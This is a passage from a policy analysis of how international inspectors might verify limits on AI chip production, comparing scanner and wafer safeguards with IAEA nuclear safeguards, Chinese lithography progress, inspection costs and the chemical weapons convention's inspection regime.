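A photograph of the reticle might reveal dense blocks of circuits for multiplying matrices and unusually large connections at the edges. But if the designer sells one chiplet in a laptop and puts 16 of the same chiplets in an accelerator, nobody at the factory could tell which product a chiplet was for. A rule that applied to individual dies might then not cover the accelerator.

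Inspectors would have to follow the chiplets to the packaging plant, where they could compare the number received with the number in finished products, rejects and stock. All 160,000 chiplets for the batch would weigh about 30 kg, so somebody could easily move them to another building. The agreement should apply its limit to the whole package, and factories should report where they send every wafer of chiplets that could be used this way.

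### Too many copies of a legal accelerator

Suppose a factory is allowed to make one million accelerators a year and secretly makes 10,000 more. The reticles and chips all match the declared design, so checking the design would not reveal the extra production. This is equivalent to an enrichment plant producing undeclared LEU at the normal enrichment, which the pipe monitor would not reveal either.

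The exposure record can help because a working chip needs every one of its layers. Let $E_j$ be the number of wafer exposures made with the reticle for layer $j$, and $W_j$ the number of declared wafers that reached that layer. Then the number $U$ of undeclared wafers that went through the whole process is at most

$$U \le \min_j\,(E_j - W_j).$$

Extra exposures are not suspicious in themselves, because a factory can often strip the film from a badly printed layer and print it again. A million accelerators take about 46,000 wafers, so reprinting 2% of the wafers would add 920 exposures to a layer, enough to hide the 461 wafers of the undeclared batch. But if another layer had only 100 extra exposures, no more than 100 undeclared wafers could have been completed. To hide the whole batch, the operator would have to invent hundreds of reprints for every layer, and inspectors could ask for the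 measurements that showed why each reprint was needed.

This count comes closer to a material balance than weighing silicon could, but it depends on a trustworthy counter and on knowing about every copy of the reticles. Factories often have spare reticles for a popular product, and an operator with a complete hidden set could print extra wafers without adding to the declared count. Inspectors checking the quantity of a legal chip would therefore still have to account for its reticles and for scrapped wafers.

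### Where inspectors would stand

An inspector watching a scanner from the outside would learn little beyond whether it was running, because the evidence of misuse lies in the design and the count. Four other places look more useful to inspect.

| Place | Inspectors' work | Misuse they might find | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reticle workshop and store | Account for blanks and photograph new designs | An undeclared design | Reticles made elsewhere |
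| Reticle and wafer ports | Compare the plate in use with the record and count exposures | A substituted reticle or extra copies | Scanners with unreliable records |
| Wafer test area | Examine wafers chosen at random | A false label | Wafers that bypass the area |
| Packaging plant | Compare dies received with products shipped | Chiplets turned into accelerators | Dies sent to another plant |

Inspectors could check the ports at random instead of watching them constantly. In the earlier example of a factory making 30,000 wafers a month, lots of 25 wafers pass through the EUV scanners 72,000 times in three months. An undeclared batch of 461 wafers would account for about 380 of those passes. If inspectors checked the reticle on randomly chosen passes, they would need about 565 checks, or six to seven a day, for a 95% chance of finding at least one false reticle.

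Inspectors could hardly open the scanner to look at the reticle, because an EUV reticle travels in a protective case and must stay extremely clean. Instead, an inspector already in the building could wait at the scanner's port, seal the case as it came out and take it to the factory's own reticle inspection machine. The inspector would first have to test that machine with a plate whose pattern the inspectorate already knew.

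## Undeclared machines and incomplete declarations

An inspector at a scanner's port can catch a false reticle only if the inspectorate knows that the scanner exists. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing required. The checks at a declared plant mainly test correctness. A state could declare one enrichment plant and pass every check there for 20 years while secretly running a second plant inside a mountain, using uranium that never appeared in the accounts.

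Better checks at the declared plant would not solve this, because a violator can choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Let $D_1$ be the chance of detecting a violation at declared sites and $D_2$ the chance of detecting one at a hidden site. A state that can use either route, and has a fair idea of both figures, faces a detection probability of only

$$D = \min(D_1, D_2).$$

If $D_1$ is 90% and $D_2$ is 20%, raising $D_1$ to 100% leaves $D$ at 20%.

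### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA knew about this gap long before 1991. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that the agency expected a state making a bomb to have hidden facilities, so it looked for links between these and declared facilities, such as uranium disappearing from a declared plant. The agency also recognised that a state might run an entirely separate programme, but it thought that inspectors could not detect one and that governments would not accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States". It expected to be told if another country's intelligence service found something.

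Iraq had a programme of this kind, even though it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspections before the 1991 Gulf War did not detect the undeclared work. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA extensive access, and inspectors found undeclared nuclear material, work on uranium enrichment and a weapon design. In principle, the agency could have demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site before the war, but it didn't know where to go.

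In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, if the agency had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activities. The agency invoked this right in North Korea a year later, after finding evidence of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and the Board found it in non-compliance. The right of access was useful even without a visit, because the refusal gave the Board definite grounds to act.

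The IAEA began a wider reform, Programme 93+2, in 1993. Some of the new measures, including environmental sampling and unannounced inspections at declared plants, needed no new legal authority. Those that did became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires the equipment declarations described earlier and gives inspectors access to nuclear-related places outside declared facilities. By 2020, according to Carlson and colleagues, 54 of the 63 states with comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities had a protocol in force. The IAEA will not conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use unless the state has one.

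*IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) reports that some governments have again challenged the agency's authority to verify that states' declarations are complete. From 2012 to 2014, several states also objected that the IAEA's method of evaluating each state as a whole could produce politically motivated conclusions. That worry is reasonable, since evidence about hidden sites often comes from a state's rivals. Negotiators of a chip agreement could at least avoid the dispute over legal authority by writing the duty to check completeness into the text.

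### South Africa's first declaration

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, after making HEU for years at a pilot plant outside safeguards. Inspectors could weigh and measure the stock it declared, but this tested only whether the declaration was correct. To test whether it was complete, they had to work out how much HEU the plant had ever made. They went through the operating records of the plant, which had closed in 1990, and compared its possible production with the declared stock.

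In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors could then examine the weapons programme's records as well. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

Small errors matter in this kind of reconstruction. If a plant has left 500 tonnes of tails and its records understate their share of uranium-235 by 0.01 percentage points, the accounts would be short by 50 kg of uranium-235, which is two significant quantities of HEU. Inspectors can find the mistake by measuring the tails again if they are still in storage.

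Old chip production is harder to check this way, because a factory that shipped its wafers two years ago no longer has them to remeasure. The opening declarations of accelerators would therefore have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for.

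### Sales records as a completeness test

It is easier to check whether a state has declared all its scanners than whether it has declared all its HEU or chips. The inspectors in South Africa relied heavily on records kept by the state they were checking. When a Chinese company buys a Dutch scanner, other parties hold records that the buyer cannot alter, including the seller's invoice and installation records, the freight company's papers and possibly a Dutch export licence.

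Inspectors could use such records to calculate how many scanners a state ought to declare. This test is inferred from nuclear practice. If $B$ is the number its companies bought from manufacturers, $R_{in}$ and $R_{out}$ are second-hand machines entering and leaving the country, and $X$ is the number destroyed under inspection, the declaration should list

$$E = B + R_{in} - R_{out} - X.$$

If the records list 300 machines and the state declares 297, inspectors can ask about the three missing serial numbers without first searching the country.

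A manufacturer can know about machines in factories that few intelligence analysts would watch. According to the Russian-language report *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026), Hanwang Microelectronics has installed two ASML scanners at a new plant in Liaoning province that will make sensor chips, and ASML is involved in the work there. ASML therefore knows where these scanners are, even though they are probably too old for the list proposed earlier, since the plant will use 8-inch wafers.

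Centrifuges rarely leave such a trail. Pakistan built its own using designs taken from Urenco. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan then supplied designs and parts to Iran, which went on to make thousands of centrifuges. The network had as much reason as Iran to hide the sales, and once Iran could make the machines itself, there were no sales to trace. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz to the public in 2002.

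### What the sales records miss

Resale is the simplest way for a scanner to drop out of the manufacturer's records. According to anonymous sources cited by Reuters in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Daily Sabah, 2025), international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and intermediary companies sometimes conceal the final buyer. Reuters also found auctions of older ASML lithography equipment in China as recently as October 2025. If each resale has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, only 73% of machines will have a complete ownership record after three resales.

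The test would work best for EUV machines, because there are few of them and their owners depend on ASML for maintenance. It would work less well for immersion DUV machines. Some of these have been in use for many years, and older scanners are the most likely to have changed hands several times.

A register of whole machines would also miss spare parts. The Reuters sources said that engineers in China were salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them. The same gap in tracking parts has made the 2026 dispute over a missing EUV machine hard to settle.

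Domestic production is a more serious problem because there is no independent seller. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV scanners (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with deliveries to SMIC and other large Chinese chipmakers. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Inspectors could compare its sales records with its customers' declarations, but the Chinese government could arrange for both to omit a machine.

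Omitting even one scanner from a declaration could matter, because by the earlier estimate an immersion scanner running at half speed could print enough dies for 64,000 accelerators a year. A Chinese machine with a quarter of that output could print enough for 16,000, if its owner had the rest of a factory and similar yields.

Foreign suppliers might provide a partial check for a while. Some critical components still come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of The Information's report. If each machine needs one of a certain Japanese component, Aishengna can't have built more machines than the number of those components delivered. The check would stop working once a Chinese company could make the component.

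### How far China has got with its own scanners

China already makes scanners for older chips. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports a claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) that several of its dry DUV machines have run for long periods on production lines. Global Times is a state newspaper repeating a company's claim, but the claim is plausible because dry DUV technology is much less demanding.

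Immersion DUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters' source expected Aishengna's machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts China's five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130.

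China has a prototype EUV machine but no EUV production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed the prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The team had particular trouble obtaining optics comparable to Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips, though China already knows that the technology works.

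Later news has mostly been about components. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, switched off, and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. ASML had introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which cites Tom's Hardware. Langdao seems to have measured output at the plasma that emits the light, whereas ASML measures the power that remains further along the light's path, so the real gap is probably larger.

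Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November to develop its own prototype source. Its chief executive says the source is already suitable for inspecting chips and developing light-sensitive films, according to the Russian-language *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). EUVIC uses solid-state lasers instead of the industry's usual carbon dioxide lasers, and arrays of small mirrors instead of a single large mirror. An inspectorate that looked only for purchases of ASML-style components could miss a machine built this way.

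*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that the announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are futile.

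These experts are judging commercial chipmaking, and a state that wanted one secret batch could accept much worse performance. Suppose a scanner had a 15-watt source and its speed fell in proportion, from 200 exposures an hour to 12. The 9,220 EUV exposures for the batch of 10,000 accelerators would then take 32 days, or a little over five months if only a fifth of the light were usable. Both estimates assume optics and alignment good enough to print working chips, which nobody has reported from the Chinese prototype. But a prototype that can print working chips belongs on the register, even if no company would buy it.

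### How a hidden site might give itself away

The table compares the evidence that might reveal each kind of site. The chip column is inferred from how factories work.

| Evidence | Hidden enrichment plant | Hidden chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Uranium particles with an unexpected enrichment | Chemicals that ordinary chip factories also use |
| Purchases | Rotor materials, vacuum equipment, uranium | Scanner parts, reticle blanks, specialised films and gases |
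| Electricity | Often too little to stand out | A large, steady load, like many other industries |
| Staff | A small specialist workforce | Engineers from many fields, often with known careers |
| Satellite images | Construction, tunnels and security | A large building with heavy ventilation and gas supplies |

Environmental sampling is the main advantage nuclear inspectors have over inspectors of chip factories. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran, Kalaye Electric, before letting the IAEA take samples there. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the site. No comparable trace would show whether a building had been used to print accelerators or phone processors. However, EUV machines use molten tin and a lot of hydrogen, so inspectors would have reason to ask about large hydrogen deliveries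 to a factory that claimed to have only DUV scanners.

An undeclared chip factory would be easier to detect from its electricity use than an undeclared centrifuge plant. If a modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of separative work, the 4,600 kg of separative work needed for one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year would take an average of 26 kilowatts. The rest of the building would add to this, but the total could still be similar to an ordinary workshop's. A single EUV scanner uses about a megawatt, and the clean room around it needs much more. However, Koopmanschap and Barten list chip factories alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as sites with large continuous loads. Electricity records could therefore give inspectors a list of sites to check, but not show which of them made chips.

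The Shenzhen project shows that staff can reveal a lot about a secret effort, but also that a government can keep them quiet for months. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, and some recruits worked under false names. Reuters reported on the prototype only in December 2025, months after its completion. Signs of the wider effort were already public. A team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. An inspectorate could have read the patents and the advertisement without any right of access, but neither would have led it to the building that housed the prototype.

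A state with a large chip industry could hide undeclared scanners in a factory that openly makes sensors or power chips, where the clean room, chemical deliveries and electricity use would look normal. Satellite images would be of little help in finding them, but an inspector who got inside could quickly recognise a machine the size of a bus.

The most useful part of the Additional Protocol for a chip agreement may therefore be its access to places outside declared facilities. Suppose a country has 200 chip factories with no declared scanners, and one of them contains hidden scanners. If inspectors visited a new random sample of 40 of them each year, they would have a 20% chance of reaching that factory in the first year and a 67% chance within five years. Such systematic visits would require stronger access rights than the Additional Protocol gives.

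### Whether a secret factory could make AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that factories making frontier AI chips will remain too large and complex to hide for some years. They think covert factories will become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Their taxonomy contains no calculation or source for either claim.

The first claim is convincing for most countries. A hidden factory would need dozens of kinds of machines besides the scanner, and people who could make them work together. It would also need parts that few companies supply, such as high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make. If each accelerator took eight stacks of memory, 10,000 accelerators would need 80,000 stacks, and the supplier would probably ask where they were going.

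The claim is weaker for China, which already has the engineers, many of the machines and a legitimate industry that could conceal secret work. The Shenzhen team kept a machine secret even though it filled most of a factory floor. However, that machine had not produced any chips, and keeping it secret was far easier than running a whole production line in secret.

The prediction about falling thresholds depends on what the hidden factory would make. Needing fewer chips does not make the factory much simpler, since 17 wafers go through the same hundreds of steps as 461. It becomes simpler only if the lower threshold lets the state use older chips. Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017 made on a 12-nanometre process without EUV, has about an eighth of an H100's nominal speed at 16-bit precision. If the threshold fell to 370 H100s, about 2,900 V100s would reach it. At 62 dies per wafer and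 a 70% yield, making them would take fewer than 70 wafers.

A factory for such chips would still need immersion scanners and would be a major industrial project. But it would need no EUV machines, and far more engineers know how to run a process of that generation. So Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about the direction, although the factory would not shrink in proportion to the number of chips.

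They also expect covert factories to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centres inspectors would have to find at the same threshold. They seem right about size, because 370 H100s draw only about 370 kilowatts and would fit in a few shipping containers. But a factory disguised as an ordinary chip plant could be harder to identify than its size suggests.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that inspectors who track all new chips need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. But even one secret factory would keep producing untracked chips, so inspectors would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment more closely as thresholds fall. It would be better to start earlier, while most advanced scanners still come from foreign sellers whose records inspectors can compare with a state's declaration.

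## Whether a mostly civilian industry can be safeguarded

Tracking every advanced scanner would bring inspectors into factories that mostly make chips for phones and computers. The owners could object that inspections would burden a whole lawful industry to catch a violation that may never happen. Epoch AI estimates that 3.2–3.5 million wafers of the 3–5-nanometre generations were supplied for 2025's chips. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of them. The undeclared batch of 10,000 accelerators in the earlier examples takes 461 wafers, or about one in every 7,300 of the total supply.

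### Enrichment is mostly civilian too

The IAEA routinely looks for rare violations in a large, lawful industry, including at commercial enrichment plants that make reactor fuel. In 2023 it had 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards. A state that took one significant quantity would be taking a smaller share of that total than the 461 wafers are of their total. The comparison is rough, because much of the nuclear material is plutonium inside spent fuel, which is hard to steal or use.

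The IAEA usually finds nothing wrong. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it could conclude this only about declared material. Governments pay for these findings because they want to know that their neighbours are keeping their promises.

Inspectors also don't have to examine everything a lawful factory makes. The random checks described earlier for 461 mislabelled wafers would cover about 0.65% of the output, and that share stays the same in a bigger factory.

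### AI's growing share of the wafers

To calculate its 12%, Epoch AI estimated total wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up the result to include TSMC's competitors. For demand, it estimated chip sales from company accounts and converted them into wafers using die sizes and yields, many of which are also estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the figures leave out several smaller designers, including Meta and Microsoft, so the true share was probably a little higher. The figures are also of little use for assessing Chinese factories that depend on DUV scanners, because they exclude 7-nanometre wafers.

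AI's share is rising quickly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Part of the jump from 12% comes from a different way of counting, since these figures cover only the 3-nanometre generation and include the processors and networking chips that surround accelerators in a data centre. But all the main accelerator families are moving to this generation, and phone makers will soon be minor customers for it.

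As accelerators take a larger share of production, the complaint that safeguards burden unrelated products weakens, and false labels become easier to find. An operator who mislabels accelerator wafers has to hide them among wafers declared as other products. In a factory making 360,000 wafers a year, if accelerators are 12% of production, inspectors need to check about 2,050 of the other wafers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 461 mislabelled ones. At 60% they need to check about 930, and at 86% about 330. However, extra copies of a legal accelerator become harder to notice, because 461 wafers are 1.1% of all accelerator wafers at a 12% share but 0.15% at 86%.

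The owner would also lose more from a delay, because the inspected product would make up most of its business. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which would leave no idle time for inspections.

Exempting phone production would be a mistake even if phone chips were made in separate factories. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, given enough memory and packaging. That is 70 times the size of the batch inspectors are trying to detect.

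Inspections would burden the phone industry less at packaging plants than at wafer fabs. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining that memory to logic dies. Inspectors at these plants would therefore rarely disturb a phone maker. An agreement could put many of its inspectors there and sample wafers more lightly. It would still need some wafer checks, because a state could stockpile finished dies or package them by another method.

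### A civilian product that is ready to use

The comparison with enrichment is much weaker once the product leaves the plant. A state would need months to enrich reactor fuel further and turn it into weapon parts, but an accelerator can be used for training without further processing. A company that bought 100,000 H100s to run a chatbot could use them to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in under three hours.

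Separated plutonium is a closer nuclear parallel than reactor fuel. Japan built the Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for civilian reactors, but a state could use that plutonium in a weapon without enriching anything. The IAEA does not forbid such plants, but it inspects them more intensively and sets shorter deadlines for detecting diversion.

Brundage discusses the same difficulty in terms of breakout time, the time a state needs to build a weapon after deciding to do so. The 2015 Iran deal aimed for about a year. He thinks nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI, but that some important changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months.

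If the answer is hours, inspectors could not visit often enough and would need continuous monitoring in the data centres. The value of the factory inspections then depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps the number of accelerators, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, inspectors can verify the cap at the factory without knowing what the buyers do. If it limits training, inspectors learn from the factory count only how many accelerators they need to find and watch elsewhere. Many lawful data centre owners would then face more intrusion than the chipmakers.

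### How much inspection it would take

The IAEA's totals show roughly how much work safeguards involve. Most of the 2025 figures below come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of places comes from Elbalad News, an Arabic-language outlet that summarised the agency's annual statement. The 2023 figures come from the IAEA itself.

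| Measure | Total | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | More than 1,400 | 2025 |
| Verifications in the field | Nearly 3,000 | 2025 |
| Seals verified | More than 24,000 | 2025 |
| Surveillance cameras | Nearly 1,400 | 2025 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 2023 |
| Regular safeguards budget | €162 million | 2023 |
| Additional contributions | €28 million | 2023 |

Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 cutting-edge chip factories in 2024, so the IAEA covers at least 70 times as many places. The count depends on how a factory is defined. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC aims to start making 2-nanometre chips at five facilities within a year, but these are construction phases at only two fabs.

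The ratio also makes chip inspection look easier than it is, because the IAEA averaged only ten or eleven days in the field per facility or location in 2023. Inspectors would have to be in a chip factory all the time for surprise checks to work. Two inspectors on each of three daily shifts would work 2,190 inspector-days a year. Twenty factories would need 43,800, about three times the IAEA's total.

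In 2023 the IAEA spent about €13,300 per day in the field, including laboratories, equipment and office staff. At that rate, inspecting 20 factories would cost around €580 million a year. That is a large budget for an international inspectorate, but only a little over 1% of the $53 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers' AI chips cost to produce in 2025. If the industry paid, cost would not be a good reason to reject inspections.

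Extending the agreement beyond the most advanced factories to older DUV factories, reticle workshops and packaging plants might bring the number of sites to 100, which would raise the cost to about €2.9 billion at the same level of staffing. Neither figure includes data centres or the production that factories would lose while inspectors examined a machine.

Recruitment could be difficult too. International arms inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap is probably smaller for people who know lithography, but ASML and the chipmakers would compete for them.

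The work would also grow faster than it does at the IAEA. The agency's booklet *IAEA Safeguards: Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2020) gives a total of 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards in 2018, which means the total rose by 11% in five years. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi was already complaining in 2020 that funding had not kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of this growth comes from better chips, so the number of wafers grows more slowly, but an inspectorate with a fixed budget would still soon fall behind.

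Designing new factories with inspections in mind would help. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* explains that the IAEA's Safeguards by Design programme for nuclear plants reduces the burden on operators and the risk of costly retrofits. TSMC is already putting up new buildings, and planning for cameras and secure counters now would cost less than adding them to a crowded production line later.

### What states would get in return

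Governments accepted nuclear inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and place all their nuclear material under safeguards. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the IAEA can help them obtain, and they gain assurance that their neighbours are keeping the same promise. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

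China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States accept much less inspection. Each decides which civilian facilities to offer, and the IAEA selects a few. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries, according to *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

A chip agreement couldn't copy this exemption. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so exempting the two leading powers would exempt about four-fifths of the hardware. The nuclear exemption is easier to defend because watching reactor fuel in a country that already has bombs prevents very little. In AI, the leading powers are the states most likely to train the models an agreement would restrict.

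The United States and the Soviet Union once accepted equal inspection of each other's factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They were looking for a particular missile, so they could do much of their work at the gate. Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would see only boxes, so the United States and China would have to let them much further inside.

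Equal rules would also expose the United States and China unequally. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and it makes many of them in Taiwan for American designers. International inspectors there might see the next generation of American accelerators, while inspectors in China would mostly see older processes. Taiwan's political status would complicate the negotiations, though JAEA notes that IAEA safeguards already cover Taiwan in addition to 190 states.

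The obvious offer to China is lawful access to machines and maintenance that export controls deny it or may soon deny it. ASML and the Dutch government would benefit too, since ASML could sell to a large market without another dispute over missing machines. Nvidia might be able to sell more accelerators to declared Chinese data centres. States without chip factories could receive guaranteed access to computing power, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to reactor technology.

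The American government would be reluctant to make this offer because it would give up part of the lead that its controls are meant to protect. China would also have less reason to accept as its own scanners improved. Assurance about the other side is probably the only benefit large enough to persuade Washington, and it would matter only to a government that feared its rival's AI more than it valued its own freedom to build. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the use of atomic bombs in the Second World War made the danger plain before states created the IAEA. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat, and equal inspection looks unlikely unless that changes.

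### Two views of the nuclear comparison

Some critics think negotiators should not start from nuclear safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. It adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium that states can withhold. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

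The strongest objection to scanner safeguards is that the value of accelerators grows gradually. No number of them changes a state's position as sharply as a first bomb does. Negotiators could still choose a threshold, as governments do for speed limits, but they would have to keep defending it. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

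AI Frontiers' claim about inputs is less convincing for scanners. AI Frontiers acknowledges that advanced chipmaking depends on TSMC and ASML but expects Chinese companies to catch up, and it cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that export controls can be evaded. Smuggling is a good argument against relying on export controls alone, but it is also a reason to count chips at the factory, because otherwise nobody knows how many have gone missing. Centrifuge technology also spread, through A. Q. Khan's network, without making enrichment safeguards useless.

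The AI Frontiers article instead recommends building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Standards bodies are a sensible model for AI used in medicine or bank lending, where most developers want to sell a product that works. But they would not tell the United States how many accelerators China had made, or the reverse. The article therefore makes a good case against treating all of AI like a weapon, but it offers no replacement for verification if rivals agree to a limit.

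Brundage thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe. He considers chip supply chains much easier to monitor because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. His argument compares suppliers with states that already have the weapon, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of inspection very well. The growing number of Chinese DUV scanners weakens it further. Still, the concentration of suppliers makes it easier to compile a register of machines.

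He defends the IAEA model only in part. An inspectorate needs access to facilities and enough credibility for rivals to accept its findings. He argued in 2025 that the IAEA largely had both in Iran, which was bombed anyway. He also expects that tracking the ten largest data centres will be much easier than tracking the top thousand or learning whether a company has switched off an important safety feature. Factory inspections could help with the smaller data centres by showing how many chips they might contain, but they could not show whether a safety feature was switched off.

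### How chemical inspectors treat civilian industry

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties nearly always rely on the parties to inspect each other, while multilateral ones use institutional inspectors about ten times as often. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring far more.

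The OPCW is a relevant model for scanners because chemical plants, like chip factories, make a wide range of ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by danger and commercial use. It also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The chip column in the table is inferred.

| Chemical category | Example | Possible chip counterpart |
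|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives | Sarin | Designs that the agreement bans |
| Schedule 2: dangerous ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Accelerators that owners must register |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a poison gas | Gaming chips that could also train AI |
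| Other large organic chemical plants | A plant making an unlisted solvent | Factories with listed scanners but no restricted designs |

Companies report their activities to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. The rules are lighter for less dangerous chemicals. A plant site must declare production of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year and is open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes. Inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no longer than 24 hours. At a Schedule 2 plant they give two days' notice and may stay for up to four days. They check that production matches the declaration and, above all, that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

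For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the convention also limits annual inspections in each country to three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 200 such sites would receive at most 13 a year. This keeps the burden on industry small, but most sites are likely to go years without a visit.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see dual use as a weakness of their comparison, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Unlike sarin, however, phosgene has killed soldiers and is now a routine industrial ingredient. The OPCW therefore already deals with products that can be lawful or dangerous depending on the customer. It relies on quantities, declared purposes and trade controls, and it cannot follow every tonne to its final use.

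The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system suits chip factories better than nuclear safeguards do in two ways. Its obligations are formally the same for every member, with no exemption for great powers, and its lists of chemicals let inspectors concentrate on the riskiest plants while sampling the rest. A lithography agreement could also match inspections to risk, with permanent inspectors where scanners print accelerators and occasional visits where they print only sensor chips.

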